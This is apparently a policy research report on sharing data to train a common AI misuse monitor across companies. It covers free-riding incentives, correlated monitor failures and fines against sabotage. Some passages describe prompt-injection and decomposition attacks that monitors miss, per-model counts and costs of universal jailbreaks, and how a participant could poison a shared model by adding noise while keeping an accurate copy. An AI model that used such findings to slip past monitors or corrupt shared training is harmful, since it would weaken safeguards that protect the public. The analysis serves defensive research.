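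Rare harms make a monitor hard to test as well as hard to train. If a monitor catches all three of a company's test cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. If five companies pool their cases and the monitor catches all 15, the upper limit falls to 18%. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty for a dangerous harm, but less than any of the companies could achieve with only its own three cases.

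These gains depend on the companies encountering the same harm and recognising that it is the same. If A files its two cases under "chemistry" and B files its own under "weapons", the operator may never notice that they belong together.

### Harms that nobody has recorded

A monitor also has to detect attacks that none of the companies has seen. Training on cyberattack conversations helped a monitor recognise dangerous actions by agents, as described earlier, and Martin and Roger found that such conversations still helped when they outnumbered the agent logs in the training data by 14 to 1. A company with few agent logs could therefore benefit from training a monitor with rivals that have only chat records.

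Training monitors to detect particular harms sometimes made them ignore their instructions. A model trained to detect cyberattacks began flagging chemical harms and misinformation when asked only about cyberattacks. Another, asked whether the user was French, kept answering "yes" when it saw the kinds of harm it had seen in training. Further training in following general instructions largely fixed both problems. With a shared monitor, the first problem could give one company flags for subjects it never asked the monitor to cover, because another company supplied most of the data.

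The question a company asks its monitor may matter more than extra data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 agent transcripts. Some contained decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. Others contained prompt injections, in which an attacker places instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

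The researchers scored each monitor by how often it ranked a harmful transcript above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monitors that judged the conversation's content scored 0.52 on prompt injections. Monitors that judged what the agent was doing scored 0.99 on prompt injections and 0.95 on decomposition attacks. Even these better monitors were poor at flagging decomposition attacks at the right moment, after the agent's first harmful step but before it finished the task. The five companies could share what they learn about what a monitor should judge without pooling any records, but if they all relied on a shared monitor designed to judge the wrong thing, all five would be exposed.

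The underlying model matters too. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested five specialised detection products and found that some recognised familiar jailbreaks but missed nearly all plainly worded harmful questions. General-purpose language models, asked simply whether a request was harmful, did better overall. The models tested are now old, and the study didn't cover the monitors that leading AI companies use internally. Still, the results suggest that a company with a strong language model may gain less from pooling than Swift's doubling implies.

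### When every company has the same gap

Suppose that each of the five companies has its own monitor, that each monitor misses 10% of attack types, and that the misses are independent, so one monitor missing a type makes the others no more or less likely to miss it. The chance that at least one monitor misses a given type is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. The chance that all five miss it is $0.1^5$, or 0.001%.

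Now suppose the companies replace their monitors with a shared one that misses only 5%. Any attack type that gets past it at one company gets past it at all of them, so both figures become 5%.

The chance of at least one miss matters most when a single miss lets an attacker succeed. Someone who wants instructions for making a biological weapon needs only one AI system to provide them, and can try the five companies' systems in turn. In this case the shared monitor is much better, with a 5% chance of at least one miss against 41% for separate monitors.

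The chance that all five companies miss an attack matters more when simultaneous failures do more damage than separate ones. If attackers can use all five companies' agents to break into hospitals at once, there may be too few security staff to respond everywhere. Failing together also delays discovery. With separate monitors, one company may catch an attack that the others miss and warn them, but if they all use the same monitor, they may all miss it until the damage is done.

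Simultaneous failures have to be considerably more damaging than the same number of separate failures before they outweigh the shared monitor's lower miss rate. On average, an attack type gets through at 0.5 companies with separate monitors and 0.25 with the shared one, so the shared monitor halves the damage if damage is proportional to the number of companies affected. But if damage grows with the square of that number, an attack does 1 unit of damage when it gets through at one company, 4 at two and 25 at all five. The average damage is then 0.70 units with separate monitors and 1.25 with the shared one.

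### Separate monitors make some of the same mistakes

Real monitors are unlikely to fail independently. Companies train them on many of the same public jailbreaks, and members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange private ones too. Some attacks are also harder to recognise than others.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 attack types are hard for all five separate monitors to catch, and each monitor misses 40 of those and 60 of the other 950. Each monitor still misses 10% overall. If the misses are otherwise independent, the chance that all five miss a randomly chosen type rises from 0.001% to 1.6%. The table compares this case with the two extremes and with the shared monitor.

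| Monitors | At least one misses | All five miss | Average damage if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate, independent misses | 41% | 0.001% | 0.70 |
| Five separate, 50 types hard for all | 31% | 1.6% | 1.22 |
| Five separate, identical misses | 10% | 10% | 2.50 |
| One shared, missing 5% | 5% | 5% | 1.25 |

The more the separate monitors' mistakes overlap, the less protection the companies lose by sharing one monitor. With 50 hard types, the separate monitors do about as badly as the shared one, even when damage grows quadratically.

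The comparison also depends on the shared monitor being twice as good. If pooling reduced misses by only 4%, roughly the size of MELLODDY's gain on a different measure, the shared monitor would miss 9.6% of attack types. All five companies would fail together six times as often as with the separate monitors in the second row.

"Algorithmic monoculture" means that many organisations rely on the same or very similar models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed mathematically that competing employers can make worse hiring decisions overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. Each employer loses the benefit of the others' independent opinions.

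Different companies' language models already make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. The researchers didn't test safety monitors, but many monitors are language models and may well have the same problem.

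Mariaccia and Segerie may have found a blind spot shared by general-purpose models from six companies. All six models recognised 100% of the harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 3% to 30% of those in a category called "expert advice". The low rates could also reflect a disagreement about labels, if the companies consider most of those requests acceptable and the researchers don't. The published rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether the models missed the same requests.

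### Who would gain from sharing

In the example above, all five companies have equally good monitors, but real AI companies' safeguards vary widely. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team built jailbreaks by combining 67 basic techniques, such as role-play or encoding a request in another format. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

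| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The results may not hold for newer models. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so a score of zero doesn't mean a model is secure.

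xAI and Google, which develop Grok and Gemini, would have the most to gain from a shared monitor. Anthropic and OpenAI would supply much of the expertise but gain less for their own products, so they would have a reason to contribute as little as they can. They could still benefit commercially, because legitimate customers who dislike strict safeguards would have less reason to move to a laxer rival.

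The public would gain most if all the companies with weaker safeguards took part, because attackers can choose whichever model is easiest to jailbreak. If only xAI fixed its safeguards, the cost of the cheapest universal jailbreak in the table would rise from $58 to $278, which a terrorist group could still easily afford. If Google fixed its safeguards too, an attacker using these methods would have to spend far more or find a different approach.

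However, pooled data may not be what the weaker companies need. Timm and Struppek's team argues that companies could prevent these failures with publicly described methods that other developers already use. Google DeepMind also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so access to other members' jailbreaks was evidently not enough to protect Gemini. If a company's problem is that it hasn't built enough safeguards, a finished monitor could help quickly, but more training data would help only if the company invested in using it. Either way, the company would have to accept the extra cost and false alarms.

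### Keeping a second layer

A good shared monitor could lead companies to spend less on their own monitors. Suppose company A's monitor stops 900 of 1,000 attack types and the shared monitor stops 950. If the two make independent mistakes, A's monitor adds only 45 to the shared monitor's total. A's managers could reasonably ask why they should keep paying the full cost of a system that now adds a twentieth of the protection it provided alone. Legal responsibility for failures might discourage them from cutting that spending.

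But those 45 matter because they reduce the number of attack types that get through at A from 50 to 5. If all five companies kept their own monitors as a second layer, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of an opening at one or more companies would fall from 5% to about 2%, and the chance of an opening at all five would become negligible.

A second monitor can increase false alarms. If either monitor can block a request and each has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the combined rate could reach 0.2%. The second monitor also helps less if it is similar to the first. If A trained its own monitor on the same shared data and that monitor missed 80% of the attack types the shared one missed, it would stop only 10 more types instead of 45. A could make the monitors more different by having them examine different things. Timm and Struppek's team recommends checking the user's input, the model's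 reasoning and its output, using either the text or the model's internal activity.

The Dutch banks kept their own monitoring systems running alongside TMNL, and the EU regulation goes some way towards requiring this. A bank that acts on information from a joint system must make its own assessment rather than rely on that information alone. A similar rule for AI companies would help prevent a shared monitor's false alarms from harming innocent users.

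It would help less with misses, because the company has nothing to assess when the shared monitor doesn't flag a conversation. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations wouldn't help much either. In the earlier example, the monitor missed 200 of the 1,000 harmful conversations among 1,000,000 a day, so a random sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 200. With its own monitor, the company could rank the unflagged conversations by suspicion and have its staff read the most suspicious first.

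## Free-riding: taking the model without contributing data

Every example a company adds to a shared monitor costs money, because staff have to find the conversation, label it and remove personal details. If all the companies receive the same monitor whatever they contribute, each can save money by leaving this work to its rivals.

### Why most companies would contribute nothing

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, describe the choice with a simple formula. A participant $i$ that trains on $m$ examples gets a model with accuracy $a(m)$ and pays $c_i$ for each example, so its net benefit is

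$$u_i(m) = a(m) - c_i m$$

The cost $c_i$ is in the same units as accuracy. More data always improves accuracy, but each example adds less than the one before. A company working alone therefore collects data until the next example would add less than it costs.

One of the paper's accuracy curves is $a(m) = a_{opt} - 2\sqrt{k/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, $a_{opt}$ is the best achievable accuracy and $k$ measures how hard the task is. Let accuracy be the share of harmful conversations a monitor catches, with invented values of $a_{opt} = 0.95$ and $k = 25$. The share caught is then $0.95 - 10/\sqrt{m}$, and one more example raises it by about $5/m^{1.5}$.

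Suppose company A has the lowest cost, 0.000005 per example. Working alone, it stops at 10,000 examples, with a monitor that catches 85%. Company B's cost per example is nearly twice as high, and it stops at 6,400, with a monitor that catches 82.5%. Companies C, D and E have even higher costs and stop earlier. If the five pool their data and all receive the same monitor, their contributions change as follows.

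1. At first the pool holds what each company would have collected alone. That is well over 10,000 examples, so the next one is worth less than it costs to any of them, and they all cut back.
2. B is willing to pay for another example only while the whole pool holds fewer than 6,400. A alone supplies more than that, so B contributes nothing. C, D and E have even lower limits and also stop.
3. A can no longer rely on the others, so it goes back to 10,000 examples.

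The pool contains only the data A would have collected alone. B to E get a better monitor without contributing data, but A gains nothing, and no monitor catches more than 85%. Karimireddy and colleagues call this "catastrophic free-riding". If several companies tied for the lowest cost, they could divide the 10,000 examples in any way, but the total would be no larger.

A stops contributing too early because it ignores the benefit to the other four. If the companies counted the benefit to all five, they would want A to continue to about 29,000 examples, and the monitor would catch 89%. This calculation still leaves out the benefit to the public.

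The result is worse for tasks that are too expensive for any company to attempt alone. No company would contribute data by itself, so the pool stays empty. Detecting rare harms could be one such task, because staff may have to read thousands of conversations to find one example. Yet pooling should help most with these harms.

Free-riding would probably be less complete in practice than in this model, which treats all examples as interchangeable. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) points out that participants hold different kinds of data and care mainly about their own cases. A company that runs coding agents can't rely on A's chat records, so it would still label some of its own logs. But it would have no reason to label cases that matter only to its rivals.

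### Accuracy shaping

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy called accuracy shaping, in which the model a participant receives depends on how much it contributes. The operator publishes the rule in advance. A company that contributes no more than it would have collected alone, $m_i^*$, receives a model trained only on its own data. Beyond that point, its accuracy rises along a straight line,

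$$a(m_i^*) + (c_i + \varepsilon)(m_i - m_i^*)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small bonus. Each extra example therefore earns the company slightly more than it costs. When the line reaches the accuracy of a model trained on everyone's data, the company receives that full model. To produce the weaker versions, the operator can train on part of the pool or add noise.

The table applies the rule to the example above, but gives all five companies A's cost.

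| Arrangement | Examples from each company | Examples behind each monitor | Harmful conversations caught | Net benefit to each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 10,000 | 10,000 | 85.0% | 0.80 |
| Same monitor for all, work split equally | 2,000 | 10,000 | 85.0% | 0.84 |
| The amount that is best for the five jointly | 5,850 | 29,250 | 89.2% | 0.86 |
| Accuracy shaping | 24,260 | 121,300 | 92.1% | 0.80 |

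The paper proves that when the operator knows everyone's costs, no other rule can collect more data without leaving some participants worse off than if they trained alone. Rational participants contribute enough to receive the full model, so the operator never has to give anyone a weak one. When a task is too expensive for any single company, a large enough group can succeed by sharing the cost, but the group may also get stuck with nobody contributing. The operator can prevent this by promising to contribute some data of its own.

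The paper also proves that participants end up exactly as well off as if they had trained alone, and all the gain goes to the people who use or depend on the model. That is attractive for a safety monitor, but companies A to E might not agree to it, because they would do 12 times as much labelling as in the second row for a lower net benefit. If they wrote the operator's rules themselves, their best choice would be the third row, while a regulator might prefer the fourth.

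### When the companies compete for customers

Karimireddy and colleagues' participants don't lose anything when others get a better model. Rival companies can, and most proposed incentive schemes leave this out, according to *Cooperate to Compete* (2026). Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market*, model two firms that sell competing products and can improve them with data. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the quality of the two products after training, firm 1's profit is

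$$\Pi_1 = \frac{\left[(2-\gamma^2)\,v_1 - \gamma\, v_2\right]^2}{(1-\gamma^2)(4-\gamma^2)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how easily customers can substitute one product for the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Firm 2's profit has the same form with the qualities swapped.

Suppose both products start with quality 1. Training alone adds 0.5 to the quality of firm 1's product, because firm 1 has a lot of data, and 0.1 to that of firm 2, which has little. Pooling adds 0.55 to both. With $\gamma = 0.8$, firm 1's profit from training alone is $(1.36 \times 1.5 - 0.8 \times 1.1)^2 / 4.064 \approx 0.33$. If it pools, both qualities are 1.55 and its profit is $(1.36 \times 1.55 - 0.8 \times 1.55)^2 / 4.064 \approx 0.19$.

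| Substitution | Firm 1 alone | Firm 1 pooling | Firm 2 alone | Firm 2 pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

When customers rarely switch, firm 1 gains a little from the improvement pooling makes to its own product and loses little from the improvement to its rival's. When they switch easily, pooling removes firm 1's data advantage. With these qualities, firm 1 refuses to pool once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.22. Firm 2 could pay it to join. At $\gamma = 0.8$, firm 2 gains 0.164 from pooling and firm 1 loses 0.146, so a payment of 0.15 would leave both better off. Once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.82, firm 2's gain is too small to cover firm 1's loss.

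Once the two firms have formed a pool, both contribute all their data. An extra example raises $v_1$ and $v_2$ by the same amount. The increase in $v_1$ raises firm 1's profit, with weight $2-\gamma^2$, and the increase in $v_2$ lowers it, with weight $\gamma$. The first effect is larger whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. Karimireddy and colleagues' model, which produces catastrophic free-riding, differs mainly in that participants pay for every example, whereas Meng and colleagues' firms already own their data and can contribute it for free.

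AI companies have already labelled some conversations for their own monitors, and sharing these would cost relatively little. The main risk with this existing data is that a company with a strong monitor refuses to join. New labels cost money, so companies that do join may stop producing them and wait for others to do so.

A company may withhold data even if the data cost it nothing. In Meng and colleagues' model, a firm gets no use out of data it withholds from the pool. A real company, however, could train the shared monitor further on that data. If firm 1 contributed nothing but reached quality 1.55 this way, while firm 2 stayed at 1.1, firm 1's profit at $\gamma = 0.1$ would be 0.56 instead of 0.54, so it would prefer to withhold its data even when competition is weak.

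How much competition matters for a safety monitor depends on whether customers care about the monitor. If they choose AI systems mainly on ability and price, a company will lose few customers to a rival with a better monitor, and the cost of labelling will matter more than competition.

### Faked costs and faked data

Accuracy shaping works best if the operator knows what each company's data costs. *FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem but assumes that participants may lie about their costs. Each participant agrees to pay a penalty if it uses more or less data than it would have used alone. Since that amount of data depends on its cost, a participant could overstate the cost to make a small contribution look reasonable. In the paper's model, reporting four times the true cost halves the amount of data the operator expects.

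To discourage this, the operator collects from each participant a payment equal to its gain from joining, then sorts the participants into random groups of three. In each group, the participant with the middle reported cost wins a prize worth three times the average of the other participants' payments. Overstating its cost makes a participant more likely to be the highest of the three and miss the prize.

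The scheme assumes that each participant thinks its own cost is equally likely to be higher or lower than any other participant's. Among five AI companies that know each other well, company A may be fairly sure that its cost is the lowest. An honest report would then rarely win, so A would do better to report a higher cost.

Bornstein and colleagues tested the scheme with 16 participants training on standard image collections, and in a simulated group of hospitals learning to diagnose skin cancer. Honest participants did best in both. However, in the main tests they drew the competing costs from a range centred on each participant's true cost, so the true cost was usually near the middle. They also did not test malicious updates.

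If the operator rewards volume, E could also submit 20,000 fake conversations written by a language model. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing rewards on a comparison of each participant's submission with everyone else's. For a single feature, such as prompt length, the operator picks one of the other companies' examples at random and calculates what share of their remaining examples have shorter prompts. It then uses E's submission to predict that share, and E's reward falls with the square of the error. Genuine data gives the best prediction, and more genuine data improves it. In tests on text and images, participants who padded their data with computer-generated examples scored worse than honest ones.

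Clinton and colleagues prove that honesty is each participant's best strategy if everyone else is honest and all the data comes from the same distribution. AI companies have different customers, so the second condition is unlikely to hold. If only D serves research chemists, its genuine chemistry questions will look unusual compared with the other companies' data, and the scheme may penalise D for supplying the harmless examples that the monitor most needs. The operator also has to see the data or features computed from it, which rules out secure aggregation.

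Paying each company for the measured value of its contribution is more promising. In *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025), participants' rewards depend on a score for their own contribution instead of the shared model's accuracy. Free-riding is then no longer profitable, though nobody takes part if the costs are too high. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) warns that participants can still duplicate data to increase their rewards, or add noise to stop others benefiting, and argues that the score must depend on information none of them has. An operator could keep a secret test set and measure how much each company's data improves the monitor's results on it, but this would undervalue examples of any harm missing from the test set.

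### What happened when security firms shared information

Cybersecurity organisations have exchanged warnings about attacks for decades, and some of their experience fits the theory. The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, which is free and voluntary, passes technical signs of attacks between participants. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that one private company supplied 89% of the programme's public collection and 83% of its federal collection in 2024. By 2022, the total number of indicators had fallen from 9.9 million to about 810,000, mainly because one federal contributor left. Non-federal participants fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024.

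This resembles the model's prediction that one contributor supplies nearly all the data, but it doesn't prove free-riding. The dominant company is a platform that passes on data from its own customers, so its contribution comes from many sources. Some participants may have had little to report, and the inspector general blames inadequate recruitment for the programme's reliance on a few partners. The figures also count indicators without measuring how useful they were.

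*To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the 424 members of Switzerland's national information-sharing centre, where sharing was also voluntary, and 262 replied. Those who expected help in return shared more, and those who found sharing laborious shared less. Hoping for a better reputation made no detectable difference. The survey relied on members' own accounts and can't establish causes, but it suggests that an operator should make contributing easy and show companies what they get back.

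Groups of companies can also exclude members that take information without sharing any, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2014) notes. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of competing security companies, has made this a formal rule. Computerworld reports that members had to earn at least 10,000 points a day, with five points for each previously unseen sign of an attack and ten for each piece of context about it. A member could meet the target by sharing 400 new signs with two pieces of context for each. According to Palo Alto Networks' *We Can’t Do It Alone*, members can't pay instead of sharing.

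In SC Media's *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar*, Michael Daniel, who heads the Alliance, said that the group could expel free-riders but had never needed to. The minimum contribution may have deterred free-riding, or it may have been easy to meet. Daniel also said that when the WannaCry malware spread in 2017, security firms assumed that it arrived by email, but none of the Alliance's 14 members had seen such an email. By comparing notes, they realised it was spreading another way, which Daniel estimated saved 24 to 72 hours. A points system could miss this benefit, because a company with no incidents to contribute can still help by saying so.

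Open membership doesn't guarantee new information. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat et al., 2022) studied a free volunteer group with more than 4,000 members that formed to block malicious websites exploiting the COVID-19 pandemic. Its blocklist mostly repeated what the security industry already had. One reason was that the group checked submissions against an existing detection service, which kept false alarms low but led it to reject many of the sites volunteers reported. The group added most in its speciality, pandemic-related sites. Existing systems knew only 25.1% of those on its list, compared with 58.4% of the list as a whole. An operator that accepts only examples resembling known attacks would also filter out new information.

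### When the punishment falls on the public

Accuracy shaping discourages free-riding by giving companies that contribute too little data a worse monitor. This penalty is reasonable for a model that recommends films, but a weak safety monitor also harms people outside the company that runs it. In the earlier example, if E contributes only 2,500 examples, its monitor catches 75% of harmful conversations instead of about 92%, so it misses about three times as many. Attackers who notice may move to E's system, and their victims have no say in how much data E contributes.

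Karimireddy and colleagues answer that rational participants never let the operator carry out the threat. But real companies miscalculate, run short of staff or have a bad year. Companies may also not believe the threat. A non-profit founded to prevent misuse would be reluctant to give anyone a monitor it knew was worse, and a company that expected the non-profit to back down could free-ride anyway.

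The Shadowserver Foundation's *Shadowserver Alliance* (2026) sets out the opposite policy. The foundation, a non-profit, argues that everyone should have a free baseline of cybersecurity because even the best-defended networks suffer from weaknesses elsewhere. The same reasoning favours giving every AI company the full monitor, but the operator would then need another way to discourage free-riding.

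The operator could impose a commercial penalty by giving free-riders a version with the same miss rate but more false alarms, so that their customers would press them to contribute. However, a company that runs its own copy could raise the threshold to remove the extra false alarms, which would increase its miss rate. The penalty would work only if the operator hosted the monitor and controlled the threshold, which few companies would accept.

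A fee avoids this problem. If labelling an example costs $20, a company that should contribute 5,850 examples saves $117,000 by contributing none, and a fee of the same size cancels the saving. The operator could spend the fee on labelling or use it to persuade a company with a lot of data to join, as in Meng and colleagues' example. But money can't replace records of an attack that only one company has seen, which is a good reason for the Alliance's ban on paying instead of sharing. A very high fee could also make a company leave the project and return to its own weaker monitor.

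Minimum contributions secure data directly. They should vary with a company's size, since a target that A meets in a day might take E a year, and they should count harmless examples and new types of attack as well as volume. They are hard to enforce because expelling a company that falls short exposes the public to harm, just as weakening its monitor would. Charging the company for the shortfall is safer.

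A law can compel companies to join that would otherwise refuse, but it could backfire if it only requires them to share the data they have. Karimireddy and colleagues use the example of a government that orders makers of self-driving cars to pool their data. Each maker then collects less because it can use the others' data, and trains on about the same amount as before. A law on shared monitors would have to require companies to produce data, for example by reviewing and labelling a set number of conversations each month. Mermoud and colleagues note that organisations sometimes game mandatory sharing rules, and an AI company might do so by withholding its most embarrassing incidents.

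Governments could also pay part of the cost. The Congressional Research Service describes a US bill that offered companies a tax credit for the full cost of joining a cybersecurity sharing group. A credit for joining would do little to cover labelling, which companies have to pay for as long as the monitor is in use. In the earlier case, halving A's cost per example would raise its contribution from 10,000 to about 15,900 examples, but the other four companies would still contribute nothing unless their costs fell below A's.

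The safest combination is to give every company the full monitor, set a minimum contribution for each and charge for any shortfall. Auditors would need to check that the contributions are genuine, because a company facing a fee has a reason to send fake or worthless data.

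## Sabotage: making a rival's model worse for competitive gain

A company can go further than free-riding and sabotage its rivals by poisoning the shared monitor while keeping an accurate version for itself. Game theory suggests that competing companies would be tempted to do this. A well-designed fine could deter them, though it might also penalize honest companies. The closest real case comes from the antivirus industry, where somebody fed bad data into systems that rival companies relied on, and nobody has established who did it.

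### A game in which companies profit from their rivals' errors

Dorner and colleagues study joint training in a very simple form, in which $N$ companies all want to estimate the same number. The number could be one parameter of a monitor. Each company averages its own examples, sends the result to the operator and receives the average of everything the companies sent. Before sending its value, a company can add random noise to it. Company $i$'s reward is

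$$r_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e_j - \lambda_i e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the expected squared error of its final estimate and $\lambda_i$ measures how much it cares about its own accuracy compared with its rivals' errors. The reward rises when the company's own estimate improves and when its rivals' estimates get worse.

A company doesn't have to use the operator's average as it stands. It can subtract the effect of its own noise, as E did in the earlier example, and it can give its own data an extra weight $\beta_i$ if it distrusts what the others sent. Its expected error is then

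$$e_i = (1-\beta_i)^2\left(\frac{V}{N}+\frac{S_i}{N^2}\right) + \beta_i^2\, V + 2\beta_i(1-\beta_i)\frac{V}{N}$$

where $V$ is the error it would have with only its own data, and $S_i$ is the total variance (the average squared size) of the noise that the other companies added. The first part comes from the operator's average and the second from the company's own data. The third appears because the company's own data also form part of the average. The company's own noise is missing from the formula, so adding it harms only the others.

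Suppose companies A to E have the same kind of data, with $V = 1$, and fully trust the average, so that $\beta_i = 0$. If all five are honest, each has an error of $1/5 = 0.20$. If E adds noise with a variance of 10, the error of each of the other four rises by $10/25$ to 0.60, while E subtracts its own noise and stays at 0.20. If the four knew about the noise, they could each give their own data an extra weight of one third, which would cut their error to 0.47, still more than twice E's.

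E would gain more by adding noise with a variance of 20, and still more with 40. The other companies would respond by relying more on their own data. But the average contains some information however large the noise is, so they always do best by giving it some weight. As long as they do, E can gain by adding more noise, and so can every other company. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Dorner and colleagues prove that this game has no Nash equilibrium in which everyone's manipulation is finite.

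Real companies couldn't send extremely large values without somebody noticing. If noise has an upper limit and companies don't shift their values in a fixed direction, an equilibrium does exist, in which every company adds as much noise as it can. The paper's formulas give these results for the five companies.

| Variance of each company's noise | Best extra weight on own data | Error of every company |
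|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

In the last row, pooling barely improves on the error of 1 that each company would have alone, and no company gains an advantage over its rivals.

The game probably makes sabotage look easier than it is. A company can easily subtract its own noise from a single average. But a monitor trains over many rounds, and noise from an early round affects everything that follows, so a saboteur would have to keep estimating what the monitor would have been without it. In Dorner and colleagues' version with many rounds, a company can correct only for the noise it added in the last round. A saboteur gains less the more damage remains in its own copy of the monitor.

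### Fining companies for distance from the average

The operator can't see how much noise a company added, because it doesn't know the company's honest value. Websites that collect reviews have a similar problem, since they can't check whether a reviewer really liked a restaurant. In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed paying reviewers according to how well their ratings help to predict other people's, a method called peer prediction. Dorner and colleagues adapt it by fining each company for the distance between its value and the average. The operator shares each fine equally among the other companies, so company $i$'s net payment is

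$$p_i = C\left(d_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d_j\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the squared distance between company $i$'s value and the average of all the values, and $C$ sets the size of the fine.

When E adds noise with a variance of 10, its own expected squared distance rises by 6.4. The noise also moves the average away from the other four, so each of their distances rises by 0.4. E's net payment is therefore $6C$. With $C = 0.1$, E pays 0.6 to gain 0.4, so sabotage leaves it worse off. E breaks even at $C = 1/15$, and above that value, it is an equilibrium for all five companies to be honest. The general threshold is $1/((N-1)^2-1)$.

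If all companies are honest and have the same kind of data, the payments cancel out on average, so the scheme doesn't discourage them from joining. With five companies, each prefers joining to working alone if $\lambda_i$ is above about 0.31, so a company can care roughly three times as much about its rivals' errors as about its own and still prefer to join. Dishonest equilibria also exist, but Dorner and colleagues argue that companies would find it hard to coordinate on them.

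In practice, it is hard to set $C$ in money. If an increase of 1 in its rivals' average error is worth $30 million to E, the operator has to charge more than $2 million for each unit of squared distance. An operator that believed the increase was worth only $10 million might charge $1 million, and E would still profit from sabotage. Companies have no reason to reveal how much they would gain from a rival's mistakes. The operator would therefore probably have to set the fine well above its best estimate, which makes the scheme riskier for honest companies.

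### Two experiments and a corrected proof

Dorner and colleagues prove that, in training over many rounds, large enough fines can make the noise as small as the operator wants. The proof relies on mathematical conditions that neural networks don't meet, so they also ran experiments.

One experiment used FeMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,597 writers. Each writer acted as a participant, and in each of 10,650 rounds, three writers chosen at random sent updates. Without sabotage, the network recognised 86% of characters. The researchers then had a third of the writers add noise to their updates. At the highest noise level they describe, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose by 0.042. With a large enough fine, these writers did best by adding almost no noise. Even when the fine was four times one that already deterred the highest noise level, 90% of honest writers paid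 less than 0.006.

The second experiment trained a model to judge whether tweets were positive or negative. A lower level of noise did more damage here, raising the loss by 0.079, so the researchers needed larger fines. At the largest fine they tried, one honest participant in ten paid 0.034 or more, over 40% of the damage the fine was meant to prevent. In the FeMNIST experiment, replacing the average with the median, a form of robust aggregation, did not solve the problem, because participants could do as much damage as before by adding more noise.

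These experiments show that the fines can work on neural networks, but the participants were thousands of individuals with small amounts of data. If five AI companies trained a model together, each would have far more influence on it. The saboteurs also added random noise rather than trying to make the model fail on particular inputs.

Dorner and colleagues also proposed a version without money, in which the operator adds noise to the results it sends back to suspicious companies. Like accuracy shaping, it punishes a company by giving it a worse model. The original proof for this version (Theorem 5.2) had a flaw. The researchers found it while using a language model to try to formalise their results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They had overlooked the possibility that a company might ignore the operator's results and rely entirely on its own data.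 The operator can't punish such a company by sending it bad results, so the company can add unlimited noise to its contributions and ruin everyone else's estimates.

In the five-company example, a saboteur that does this accepts an error of 1 instead of 0.20. If it adds noise with a variance of 100, the error of any company that fully trusts the average rises by at least 4. The corrected theorem assumes that every company gives the shared result some minimum weight, which the operator can make very small by increasing the punishment.

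The flaw matters in practice because an AI company with a strong monitor of its own might not need the shared one. It could join, send misleading updates and never use the shared monitor. The version with fines still works against such a company, because it has to pay whether or not it uses the monitor.

### When the honest company is the unusual one

Like Clinton and colleagues' reward scheme, the fine can penalise an honest company for having unusual data. Suppose company D's agents face an attack that no other company has encountered, and D's honest value for one parameter is 4 while the other four companies' values are 0. With $C = 0.1$, D's net payment is 0.96, which is more than E paid for sabotage, even though D has supplied the most useful information in the pool. D could cut the payment to 0.24 by sending 2 instead of 4, but the monitor would then learn less about the attack.

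Dorner and colleagues avoid this problem in their proofs by assuming that no company can predict whether its data will be unusual. AI companies often could predict this, because they know which customers they alone serve. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that participants who expect to be far from the average may stay out, even though the model may need their data most. They also cite a proof that peer prediction leads people to report what they all know instead of the truth. For a safety monitor, this would favour familiar attacks over new ones.

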